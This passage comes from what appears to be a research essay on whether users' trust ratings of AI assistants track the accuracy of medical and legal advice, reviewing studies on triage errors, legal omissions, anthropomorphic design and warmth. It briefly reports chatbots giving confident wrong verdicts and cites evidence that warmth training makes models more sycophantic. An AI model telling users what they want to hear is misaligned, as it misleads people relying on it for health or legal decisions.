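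These results concern decisions, not trust, so they do not test the premise directly, but they do show why it is hard to satisfy. The person who asked about aspirin got a reasonable reply to what he had typed. Even a doctor reading the exchange might have approved of the reply, unless she also examined him or asked more questions. Because the failure lay in his description, a developer could not detect it from a rating of how well the reply suited that description.

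OpenAI responded that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since addressed some of the problems. The three models are from 2024, so the exact figures may well be out of date. The evidence on newer systems is mixed. *CARE-Bench* cites Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for home treatment. OpenAI objected that this study did not reflect how people actually use ChatGPT. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) supports part of that objection by attributing some of the measured failures to how researchers pose the cases.

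The errors in that test may be particularly hard for patients to spot. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told Riddle that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but had trouble with more complicated cases where it mattered how long a patient could safely wait. Many lay people would also recognise a textbook emergency. If an assistant errs only where its users can't catch the mistake, the trust they gain from easy cases will carry over to hard ones.

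Other research has found benefits. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, describes a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients who used an AI tool to assess their symptoms. Cotte and colleagues looked at both the care patients intended to seek and the care they received, and concluded that the tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. This is good evidence because it includes the care patients received. Lower uncertainty alone would not be good evidence, since a tool that wrongly reassured everyone would also reduce uncertainty.

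Google's clinical study of AMIE, in which patients' trust in AI rose after they used the system, also had encouraging results. But Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations. The study took place at one hospital without a comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Patients also had good reason to trust the system because a physician watched every conversation, which would not happen at home. Their ratings therefore don't measure how far they would, or should, trust AMIE without supervision.

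The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of how people use chatbots to assess symptoms mostly measure what people intend to do rather than whether they followed advice or sought care.

### When ratings could carry information

Trust ratings should track accuracy better when users find out whether the advice was right. A man with diabetes might ask an assistant every day how a meal will affect his blood sugar, then check with a meter two hours later. After a month he has tested 30 predictions, so he has a good idea of how reliable the assistant is, and his rating reflects that.

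How much a user learns from checking an assistant's answers depends on how common the errors are. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, the chance that its first ten answers are all correct is about 35%. For an assistant that is right 70% of the time, the chance is about 3%. A user who can check ten answers therefore gets a strong hint about which kind of assistant they have.

Trust ratings may not reflect rare, dangerous errors, because many users will not encounter one. Suppose one assistant gives potentially fatal advice once in 1,000 answers and another does so once in 100. After 50 answers each, 95% of the first assistant's users and 61% of the second's will have received no such advice. Most users of the more dangerous assistant will therefore have no reason to rate it lower than the safer one.

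For many medical questions, patients can't easily tell from the outcome whether the advice was good. Most coughs clear up whatever the patient does, so a chatbot that recommends a useless remedy will usually seem right. Other medical mistakes, like many legal ones, take months or years to emerge. Checking the advice elsewhere could reveal mistakes sooner, but few of the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey had done so. The ratings may also miss the worst outcomes, because patients who die after following bad advice can't complete a survey.

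Low ratings can help a service choose which answers to review, even when the people giving them never learn the outcome. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are inaccurate, and users judge them as people judged GPT-3's. They would call 40 of the 800 accurate answers invalid, and 26 of the 200 inaccurate ones. A doctor who reviewed those 66 answers would find errors about twice as often as in a random sample. She would miss the other 174 inaccurate answers because users had accepted them as valid.

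## Trust in legal advice, where errors are hard to see

In medicine, researchers could test the third premise by comparing lay people's ratings with doctors' judgements of the same answers. This is harder in law because two competent lawyers may disagree about an answer, the right answer in Ohio may be wrong in Texas, and a client may wait months to learn whether the advice was good. Research on trust in legal AI has mostly measured how confident people feel, without checking whether the advice justified that confidence.

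### Advice from a lawyer and from a model

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Objection Overruled!* They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts to a British legal advice forum. Three UK lawyers answered the questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered all 18. Across three experiments, 288 UK residents judged the answers.

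In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers by lawyers and nine by the model. After each one they rated the statement "I would feel confident acting on the advice provided" from 1 to 9. Only half of them saw who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the version with the source hidden.

| Average confidence in acting (1 to 9) | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
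| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

In both experiments, participants were significantly more confident about acting on the model's advice when the source was hidden. If the differences between each participant's ratings are normally distributed, the effect sizes imply that about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second rated the model's advice higher on average. When the source was shown, the difference was not significant.

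The lawyers' answers scored 6.74 without a label and 7.30 with one, although the words were the same. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt they ought to favour a lawyer. But the evidence that labels changed people's preference is weak. The relevant test only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if labels mattered as if they did not.

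In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or the model had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some people in the earlier experiments may therefore have suspected which answers came from the model and still preferred them.

Participants in these experiments rated advice about strangers' disputes and did not act on it, so the ratings measure stated confidence, not reliance. The researchers did not evaluate the accuracy of the answers, which they call inconsequential for their purpose, but it is essential to the third premise. Participants preferred the model's advice, but the results don't show whether it was better or worse than the lawyers' advice. Schneiders and colleagues have published all 36 answers and the individual ratings, so a panel of independent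 lawyers could mark the answers and find out.

The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but scored as harder to read on a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues think participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers were unpaid and had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which they would rarely do for a client. So the experiments do not show that people would prefer a chatbot to a lawyer they had hired.

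### A disputed fence

One of the 18 questions came from a person building a fence beside a neighbour who disliked its colour. The council had refused planning permission for a metal fence and insisted on basic timber. The model advised complying with the council to avoid fines and enforcement action. It also advised asking about alternatives and consulting a specialist. The lawyer answered that the owner did not need planning permission if the fence met conditions in a 2015 planning order. Those conditions concern height, not material or colour. The lawyer added that stricter limits may apply to a listed building or to a house in a conservation area or national park, and that ignoring them could lead to enforcement action and even a criminal offence.

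Suppose a participant gives the model's advice an 8 and the lawyer's a 6. She may believe that the model has the law right. She may also have no view about the law but feel safer obeying a council, because at worst she ends up with a fence she finds dull. Or she may find the lawyer's answer, with its order and exceptions, harder to put into practice. All three are good reasons to feel more confident acting on the model's advice, but only the first concerns its accuracy.

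The better course also depends on where the house stands, which the question does not say. If the lawyer described the rules correctly, an owner on an ordinary street who follows the model gives up a fence she was entitled to build. An owner in a conservation area who acts on only the lawyer's first sentence may have to tear her fence down. A participant who knows nothing about the house cannot tell which risk applies, so her rating cannot reflect it.

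If complying was the mistake, the owner will probably never find out. She puts up the timber fence, hears nothing more from the council, and concludes that the chatbot's advice was sound.

### What the answer leaves out

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes mistakes that appear in a legal text, such as an invented case, from omissions. A reader can look up a cited case and find that it does not exist. But nothing in the text points to a missing authority or fact, so the reader can find one only by redoing the work.

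Another pair of answers from Schneiders and colleagues shows how this might affect a tenant. Her landlord had told her she could keep a dog but was threatening to evict her under a "no pets" clause. The model's answer was that the landlord's spoken consent could have changed the terms of the tenancy, if she had evidence of it. The lawyer called this a hard argument to make and warned that it could fail if the lease allowed changes only in writing. A tenant who read only the model's answer would have no reason to search her lease for such a clause, or to trust the answer less for omitting it.

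Lawyers who reviewed newer chatbots found similar gaps. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested 23 models with questions based on 65 US court cases about unlicensed legal help. Four lawyers each read ten conversations. In every area of law they covered, the lawyers found that chatbots failed to ask for necessary facts. In the case of a car accident, for example, chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries, which clients often fail to mention because they focus on broken bones.

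When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale, several chatbots, including leading models from 2026, suggested options such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer would first have asked about the owner's finances, because delay might only be worthwhile if it gave the owner time to sell the house himself at a better price. The homeowner has no way to mark the chatbot down for not asking. He received clear instructions for stopping the sale, so he would probably give it a high score.

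Four lawyers are too few to show how common these faults are. They also compared the chatbots with a competent lawyer, whereas many users would otherwise have no help. That matters for judging whether a chatbot is useful on balance, but it does not make the chatbot's omissions any easier for the user to see.

### Law that changes or is unsettled

A legal answer can also become wrong because the law changes. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave 60 cases in Indian contract law to ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity early in 2026. On two sets of ten cases about long-established rules, the systems were right 80% to 100% of the time. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments, accuracy was 70% for ChatGPT, 60% for Perplexity and 50% for Meta AI.

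The researchers also asked each system to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7% of cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may have inflated these figures, because it told the systems to act as a senior judge and reach a definitive verdict. Even so, a shopkeeper would have to know that parliament had replaced the old rule to distrust a confident account of it.

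Some legal questions have no settled answer. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ruled that the amendment did not apply to contracts made before it, but in 2024 the court recalled that judgment. John and colleagues argue that a reliable system should tell the user that the point is uncertain. A confident yes or no is therefore faulty, and a user who fully trusts such an answer is trusting it too much.

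Williams writes that ground truth in legal tasks is "rarely uncontested", since it depends on jurisdiction, existing doctrine and the client's goals. This makes the premise harder to test, but researchers could still ask ten independent lawyers whether a claim would succeed. If six say yes and four say no, a sensible client should be about 60% confident, whichever way the court eventually rules. Users whose confidence stayed near 60% for such questions and rose to 95% for settled ones would be distinguishing between them in the way the premise requires.

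Questions about deadlines, fees and forms usually have a right answer, but it varies from place to place. Suppose a chatbot gives tenants in ten US states the same answer about how quickly a landlord must return a deposit, and it is right in seven. Because the tenants all read the same answer, their average ratings should be about the same in every state, so a developer could not use them to find the three states where the answer is wrong.

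### How people check legal advice

Users could make up for this by checking advice before they act. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit accounts in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. In 17.3% of the accounts, the writer described checking the advice independently, for example with another model, an official source or a professional. In 19.6%, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess it before deciding what to do. Some people may have done both, so the two figures cannot be added.

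Most of the accounts mention no check, but some writers may have made one, such as a phone call to an advice line, and not bothered to describe it. Owens and colleagues treat the reported rates as a minimum. They conclude that users cannot judge whether advice is legally correct, so they judge whether it reads like a lawyer's work, seems specific and is reassuring. A trust questionnaire would measure the same impressions.

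Comparing several models, as 15 of the writers did, is a weaker check than it looks. In the Indian study, the three systems were wrong on 30%, 40% and 50% of the ten cases that included the 2018 amendment. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong in only 6% of such cases. But John and colleagues suspect the mistakes share a cause, because the many judgments made under the old law outweigh the newer statute. If the systems tend to fail on the same cases, all three could be wrong in as many as 30%, and their agreement would make the user more confident in the mistake.

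How well Reddit users checked the advice depended on the forum. About two-thirds of the reactions in legal forums discussed the substance of the legal problem, compared with about one in nine in forums about AI tools, although posts in the AI forums drew far more reactions on average (38.4 versus 2.5).

Bad experiences may make people more careful. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. This was a convenience sample, and the students who checked more could simply have found more fabrications. An invented case is also among the easier mistakes to catch, and looking up every citation doesn't protect a student against an argument that the chatbot left out.

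A lawyer can catch such gaps for a client. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of US public defenders, one defender describes clients who arrive with material from ChatGPT and says "we have to try to talk them out of that". People who represent themselves have no lawyer to do this, yet they may carry the same responsibility as one. Under a model rule that New York's courts adopted in 2026, judges can require anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated material. Williams points out that such duties concern what people do, not how much they trust a tool. Williams also could find no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI legal writing.

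### What the public thinks of legal AI

People know that legal AI makes mistakes. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 German adults to read about a landlord and a tenant who both consult AI and then let an AI tool mediate. Respondents named errors by the AI more often than any other risk, for both consultation and mediation. On average, they still leaned slightly towards thinking that the benefits outweigh the risks, rating legal consultation 3.29 out of 5 and mediation 3.28.

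Respondents who considered AI recommendations trustworthy, fair and unbiased were more likely to say that the benefits outweigh the risks. Their self-rated knowledge of AI made no significant difference. Together, all the factors in the analysis explained only about 11% of the variation in these opinions.

These ratings concern legal AI in general, so they are little help in judging a particular answer. Someone who believes that chatbots get a fifth of legal questions wrong may still not know whether the answer about their own lease is wrong. The respondents' worries also differed from those of the lawyers in the audit by Escher and colleagues, who were concerned about missing facts. Fewer than 5% of the respondents' answers about consultation mentioned a similar problem, that a user might give the AI an incomplete or one-sided account of the dispute.

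### Late and misleading results

The results of legal advice often arrive long after the survey, too late for users to correct the trust they reported. A woman who uses a chatbot to write her will can never learn whether it worked, because it takes effect only after her death. A small business may rely on a badly drafted contract for years before anyone challenges it. Many disputes end in a settlement, so neither side learns what a court would have decided.

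Even a clear result is weak evidence about the advice, because it also depends on the facts, the judge and the other side. Suppose a tenant thinks there is an 80% chance that her chatbot's advice is sound. Suppose too that claims like hers succeed 60% of the time with sound advice and 45% of the time with unsound advice. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the advice was sound, given that she wins, is:

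(0.8 × 0.60) / (0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.45) = 0.84

If she loses, the same calculation gives 0.74. The outcome, which takes months to arrive, should therefore change her estimate by only a few points in either direction. A person with a glucose meter can test a chatbot's predictions every day, but most people are involved in too few lawsuits to learn much from the results.

Users can even get good results from bad advice. One Reddit user studied by Owens and colleagues reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Several others wrote that a lawyer-style letter had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. Such a letter may work because fighting it looks expensive, even if its legal claims are wrong. The sender's trust in the chatbot will still rise, and she may rely on it next time against an opponent who has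 a lawyer. Users reported a good result in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% of those where the opponent had one. People may be more willing to post about their victories, so these percentages are not success rates.

Court records avoid that problem, though they contain no trust ratings. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined complaints filed in US federal courts by people without lawyers and used features of the writing to flag those that AI had probably helped to draft. Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. Yet of the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest.

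This result does not show that AI harmed anyone's case. Cohen-Sasson inferred AI use from the text, and people with weaker claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, or to file only because of one. But the result is still a reason not to judge a legal document by its citations, which are among the few things a lay reader can see.

There is little evidence to settle the matter. The most useful study would ask self-represented litigants or legal aid clients how far they trust an assistant's advice, have lawyers assess that advice, and then follow the cases to their end. No such study has come to light. It would have to be large, because case results depend on much besides the advice. With the success rates in the tenant's example, researchers would need about 170 clients who followed sound advice and another 170 who followed unsound advice for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The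 study would also raise an ethical problem, because a lawyer who spots a serious mistake in the advice should tell the client before the case ends.

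## Social presence as a source of higher scores

If users can seldom tell whether medical or legal advice is correct, something other than correctness must shape their trust ratings. The argument's fourth premise is that features unrelated to the quality of the advice do not cause differences in score. Human-like design is an obvious test of this premise, because a developer can quickly give an assistant a name, a face and a friendly tone without adding to its medical or legal knowledge.

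### Presence, human-likeness, warmth and empathy

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) measured social presence, the sense of dealing with another social being, by asking participants five questions after they had chatted with an AI. It separately measured parasocial interaction, a one-sided sense of having a relationship with the chatbot. Users can sense a social being in a chatbot without feeling a bond with it, just as someone phoning a bank can be sure that a person is on the line without feeling any bond with them.

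Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) measured it with the Godspeed questionnaire, a popular set of questions about how human-like a system seems. A system can seem human-like in some ways without creating a sense of social presence. For example, a chatbot's profile photograph may look human while its stiff replies leave the user feeling that nobody is there.

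Warmth is friendliness and apparent good intent. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with competence, and divides empathy into a cognitive part, working out what someone feels, and an affective part, sharing the feeling. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (Ouyang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked how empathetic a medical chatbot seemed by asking people whether it took their psychological state into account.

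Some trust questionnaires overlap considerably with measures of social presence. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) used a questionnaire with a section on benevolence, which asks whether the agent "will act in my best interest". A user who finds a chatbot kind will probably agree, since wanting the best for someone is part of being kind. Reani and colleagues likewise distinguish affective trust, based on perceived warmth and goodwill, from cognitive trust, based on credibility and competence.

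If a friendly tone raises ratings of goodwill, the questionnaire may be working as intended. Higher ratings of accuracy would be more worrying. The trust scale that Ouyang and colleagues used includes the statement that the agent's recommendations "are generally reliable", and neither a photograph nor a kind word is evidence that they are.

### Keeping the advice identical

The cleanest way to test whether social presence raises trust scores is to keep the advice the same and change only the assistant's voice, avatar, persona or tone. Any change in the score must then come from the presentation. Researchers also need to measure reliance, because a higher score does little harm if nobody acts on the advice. They need to include some wrong advice as well, to tell whether the new presentation affects people's ability to distinguish right advice from wrong.

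Few experiments fully meet this standard. Kadambi and colleagues instructed a chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence, or of cognitive and affective empathy, while 115 people talked to it about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. On a seven-point scale, trust was 2.3 points higher at the highest level of competence than at the lowest, but only 0.6 points higher at the highest level of warmth. Almost all the gain from warmth came between the low and medium levels. Cognitive empathy added 0.5 points, and affective empathy had no detectable effect.

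Trust scores responded nearly four times as strongly to competence as to warmth, which partly supports using them as a deployment metric. But a chatbot instructed to be incompetent probably makes mistakes that are easier to notice than a subtly wrong drug dose. The chatbot also wrote new answers at each level, so the warmer answers may have differed in substance as well as tone.

### Faces and kind words in medicine

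*The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism* (2023), an early experiment on medical chatbots, showed 103 participants videos of agents that help patients find the right care. The agents varied in appearance and in whether they spoke like a person or a machine. Average social presence was 5.19 for the most human-like appearance and 4.72 for the least. Wording made about twice as much difference, with averages of 5.41 for human-like speech and 4.41 for machine-like.

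The researchers then modelled how these perceptions related to trust. A one-standard-deviation increase in social presence was associated with a 0.27-standard-deviation increase in trust. It was also associated with fewer privacy concerns, which accounted for about another 0.10 standard deviations of trust. The evidence for these links is weaker than the evidence for the effects on social presence, because the researchers controlled how the agents looked and spoke but not how present they seemed to participants. A participant who already liked medical chatbots may have rated both presence and trust highly.

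Ouyang and colleagues tested trust more directly. They showed 80 students 18 mock-up screens of a medical chatbot, each with a photograph of a woman, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon. On half the screens, the chatbot acknowledged the user's worry and offered reassurance. On the other half, it gave the same medical information in neutral language.

Students trusted the photograph most and the icon least, and they trusted all three more when the wording was reassuring. The effects were very large. Appearance accounted for 90% of the variation in trust left after removing the effects of wording and each student's general tendency to rate high or low. The photograph and the reassurance together raised trust slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

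Eye-tracking glasses showed that students spent about 13% less time looking at the text of the conversation when the chatbot had a photograph than when it had an icon, after adjusting for the size of each area. They gave the highest ratings to the version whose advice they spent the least time reading. This doesn't prove that they judged the advice less carefully, and because all the advice was sound, the experiment could not test whether they would have missed a mistake. The students also didn't have to act on the advice. In interviews, some said that their final judgement would still depend on the evidence and on whether they needed to check the information. Ouyang and colleagues warn designers against trying to maximise trust.

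The effect of human-like design may also depend on the medical problem. *Who is more trustworthy* (Chen, Wang and Qiu, 2026) compared AI and human triage doctors, who direct patients to suitable care, in four online experiments. Participants trusted the humans more, partly because they felt psychologically closer to them. For health problems that were not sensitive, participants felt about as close to a very human-like AI as to a human doctor. For sensitive problems, the human-like AI narrowed the gap, but participants still felt closer to the human doctor. A clinic that tested a friendly avatar on patients with colds might therefore overestimate how well patients worried about a sexually transmitted infection would receive it.

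### Experiments in which trust did not rise

In the largest experiment on avatars and trust, Reani and colleagues asked 1,256 people to get investment advice from one of eight versions of a chatbot. The versions differed in image (a human photograph or a picture of a computer), name ("David" or a code), and communication style (human-like or machine-like). None of these features, alone or in combination, had a significant direct effect on cognitive or affective trust.

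Participants who found the chatbot more human did trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. The researchers conclude that human-like features raise trust by making the chatbot seem more human. However, people who like AI may rate it highly on every question, whichever version they see. The high correlation with affective trust may also reflect the overlap between seeming human and seeming warm.

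The experiment found no direct effect, but it could have missed a small one. Human-like communication raised perceived human-likeness by only 0.29 points on a 7-point scale, or 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the correlation of 0.59 were entirely causal, that increase would raise affective trust by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which the experiment had slightly less than an even chance of detecting. A large effect like the one Ouyang and colleagues found is unlikely given this result.

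In the chat experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues, 868 people in Germany learned about brain–computer interfaces from a chatbot. Some talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others to InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and a concise style. Kai produced more social presence and scored 0.54 points higher on a 7-point scale of parasocial interaction. But it scored 0.15 points lower for trust (95% interval −0.37 to 0.07). That difference could be due to chance, and the interval makes it unlikely that Kai's design raised trust much.

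The researchers' analysis suggests two effects cancelled out. People who felt more social presence trusted the chatbot more, which should have given Kai an advantage of about 0.26 points. Something else about Kai seems to have lowered its score by at least as much, perhaps because its chattier style sounded less expert. If so, a developer could raise social presence considerably without changing the trust score.

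Machine-like presentation can raise trust too. In a separate experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues had 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions. When the article emphasised the risks of AI, describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points compared with a plain description. Describing it as warm and empathetic raised trust by 0.28 points, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither description raised trust when the article emphasised progress. The readers never used the chatbot, so they could judge it only from the article.

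Degachi and colleagues came closer to the full test because they included wrong advice and recorded some behaviour. They gave 57 people a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health, in either a friendly or a scientific style. Both versions gave the same facts and links, and one of the three answers contained an error that participants could find by checking the linked pages. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions.

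The chatbot's style made no significant difference to trust, agreement with the chatbot or the number of correct answers. The friendly version scored 10.1 out of 15 for benevolence and the scientific one 10.6, although the researchers had predicted that the friendly version would score higher. Some participants found the friendliness pleasant and others found it inappropriate. With fewer than 30 people per group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

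The researchers also report that people opened the source pages more often with the friendly version, but that the pattern reversed among people who find it harder to understand and use health information (low health literacy). This would be important, since it suggests that a friendly manner could encourage some people to check the sources and discourage others. But the evidence is fragile, because a few unusual people probably drove the result. Two-thirds of participants opened no links, while four people used the source pages more than 20 times each. The statistical model is meant for counts that vary about as much as their average, and these varied 16 times as much. Taken literally, one of its estimates implies that style changed the number of visits by a factor of more than 10³⁰ for some users.

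These experiments may disagree largely because they present the chatbots differently. In both medical experiments on appearance and wording, every participant saw every version, which made it easy to compare a face with an icon. In the experiments with David, Kai and the coffee adviser, each person saw only one version, and human-like design did not significantly raise trust. Users of a deployed assistant usually rate only the one they are using, so the single-version experiments are a better guide to how an avatar would affect its score. Users who have recently tried a rival assistant may behave more like the students who saw the 18 screens.

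### Warmth and wrong answers

Warmth may change what people do even if it doesn't change their trust ratings. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. Each person received three right answers and three wrong ones. The questions were general knowledge, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. (The right answer was a tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.)

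Roughly half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one that gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to continue. Everyone could search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more often with the warm version. The difference was 0.72 in log-odds (p = 0.030), which means that warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. The published estimates imply these rates for a participant with average ratings on an average question:

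| Chatbot's answer | Agreement, neutral | Agreement, warm | Odds multiplied by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 35% | 53% | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.9) |
| Right | 75% | 85% | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.8) |

The researchers stress the effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). But the two effects are almost the same size. If agreement counts as accepting advice, d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, is about 1.1 for the neutral chatbot and 1.0 for the warm one. The measure c, which is negative for people who tend to accept advice, falls from −0.15 with the neutral chatbot to −0.57 with the warm one. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree in general, with little effect on their ability to spot mistakes.

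Warmth did not significantly affect whether people checked other sources or how many questions they got right. People can agree with more of the chatbot's wrong answers without an equal fall in accuracy, because each question had four options and some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer would have chosen another wrong one.

Yazan and colleagues propose that warmth affects trust indirectly, through uncertainty. When someone checks a wrong answer and finds that other sources contradict the chatbot, she must either keep searching or decide which source to believe. In their account, the friendly tone then makes her more inclined to believe the chatbot, without her noticing. As evidence, they note that only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the answers, and four of those seven saw it as a drawback.

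This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it because the researchers did not vary how uncertain people were. If conflict between sources were essential, warmth should have mattered much less when the chatbot was right and other sources were more likely to confirm its answer. A simpler explanation would be that people are generally more agreeable towards a friendly chatbot.

The experiment measured trust only as a general attitude towards chatbots, so it can't show whether the warm version would have received a higher trust score. Its figures also don't transfer directly to medicine or law. Participants could look up a fact about a man-eating tigress in a minute, but a patient can't look up whether her own chest pain is harmless. Participants also had only ten pence at stake on each question.

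A later experiment by the same three researchers, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), had a different outcome. In it, 407 people read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It had the same set of arguments for everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not tie its explanations to the user's job or hobbies.

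Warmth did not significantly change trust or decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Warmth without personal references made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. With both warmth and personal references, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain one.

This result does not directly contradict the quiz result, since the budget had no correct answer and the assistant never recommended a decision outright. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis and praise may have made the assistant seem less competent. They also note that participants rated even the neutral version above the midpoint for warmth, which left less room for warmth to have an effect. Together, the two experiments give no basis for assuming that users will always rely more on a friendlier medical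 assistant, or that a stable trust score means the assistant's tone has no influence.

### Is feeling cared for part of trust?

Where a human-like manner does raise the trust score, people can disagree about whether this is a fault. One view is that it distorts the measurement, because a patient deciding whether to go to hospital needs to know if the advice is right, and she can't judge that from a photograph of a woman. Training assistants on user approval could make the distortion worse.

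The opposing view is that feeling cared for is part of trust. Mayer and colleagues counted benevolence among the grounds for trusting someone, and a patient can reasonably want an adviser who is on her side. She may also tell such an adviser more. In the 2023 triage experiment, trust was strongly associated (0.68) with willingness to disclose information. Combined with the links between social presence and trust, this implies that one standard deviation more social presence is associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more willingness to disclose.

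Users who disclose more could get better advice. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people often got poor results because they left out what the chatbot needed to know. A man who feels at ease might mention his erection problems, which can be an early sign of heart disease, and be advised to have his heart checked. Warmth would then be related to the quality of the advice. An experiment that gives everyone identical advice cannot detect this benefit, because nothing users reveal can change the advice they get.

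So far, little evidence supports this hopeful argument. The triage experiment measured what people said they would disclose after watching videos, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that human-like design works least well for sensitive problems, where disclosure matters most. More disclosure also carries a risk. Kadambi and colleagues warn that people may share more with a chatbot they regard as a friend, although the information goes to a company. For example, a tenant may regret telling a chatbot that she has secretly sublet a room.

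Warmth could also make the advice worse. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. A warm assistant might learn about the man's symptoms and then agree with him that they are probably just stress.

The case for warmth is stronger when someone has already checked the advice. Suppose a doctor prescribes tablets for high blood pressure, and an assistant reminds the patient to take them and answers simple questions. A patient who feels that the assistant cares may be more likely to keep taking the tablets. Because the treatment is sound, more reliance is a benefit, and a measure of affective trust could help the clinic choose between two styles of reminder. The clinic would still need to count tablets to check whether patients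 kept taking them, because none of these experiments tracked whether patients stuck to a treatment.

The same warmth is much harder to defend in an assistant that decides who needs an ambulance. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and its users respond as people did in the quiz, warmth would lead about 92 more of every 1,000 users to follow right advice and 18 more to follow wrong advice. The benefit outweighs the harm only if following wrong advice does less than about five times as much harm as following right advice does good. When an assistant tells some people with heart attacks to stay at home, the harm could easily be greater than that.

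Whether friendliness distorts a trust score depends on the decision the score is meant to support. A clinic choosing an assistant to ask patients about their drinking has good reason to care whether patients feel comfortable with it, and can then check how much they disclose. A health service choosing the more accurate of two symptom checkers should treat extra points for friendliness as measurement error.

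Both would do better to keep affective and cognitive trust separate. In the flood-barrier experiment, people with more emotional trust in the assistant were less persuaded by it, while people with more trust in its competence were more persuaded. The two associations were almost equal in size, so averaging the ratings would have hidden both. The health service could also reduce the influence of manner by giving the two symptom checkers the same name, avatar and plain style before anyone rates them. A doctor would have to confirm that the rewriting had not changed the advice, and could judge its accuracy at the same time.

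## How anxiety changes both trust scores and reliance

Giving two symptom checkers the same name and tone removes differences in presentation, but not differences between their users. One might be used for questions about travel vaccines and the other by people who have just found a lump. If fear changes how people rate advice, the second could get a lower trust score for equally good answers, which would make the argument's fourth premise false. Fear may also change whether people follow the advice, so it can distort both the trust score and its relationship to reliance.

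### Kinds of anxiety

Some people are anxious about AI itself. Yang and Sundar (2025), in *AI anxiety*, treat this anxiety as a lasting trait that arises because people cannot see how AI works. *The AI Use in Healthcare Anxiety Scale (AI-HAS) for Adult Patients* introduces a questionnaire for patients who worry about AI in their own care.

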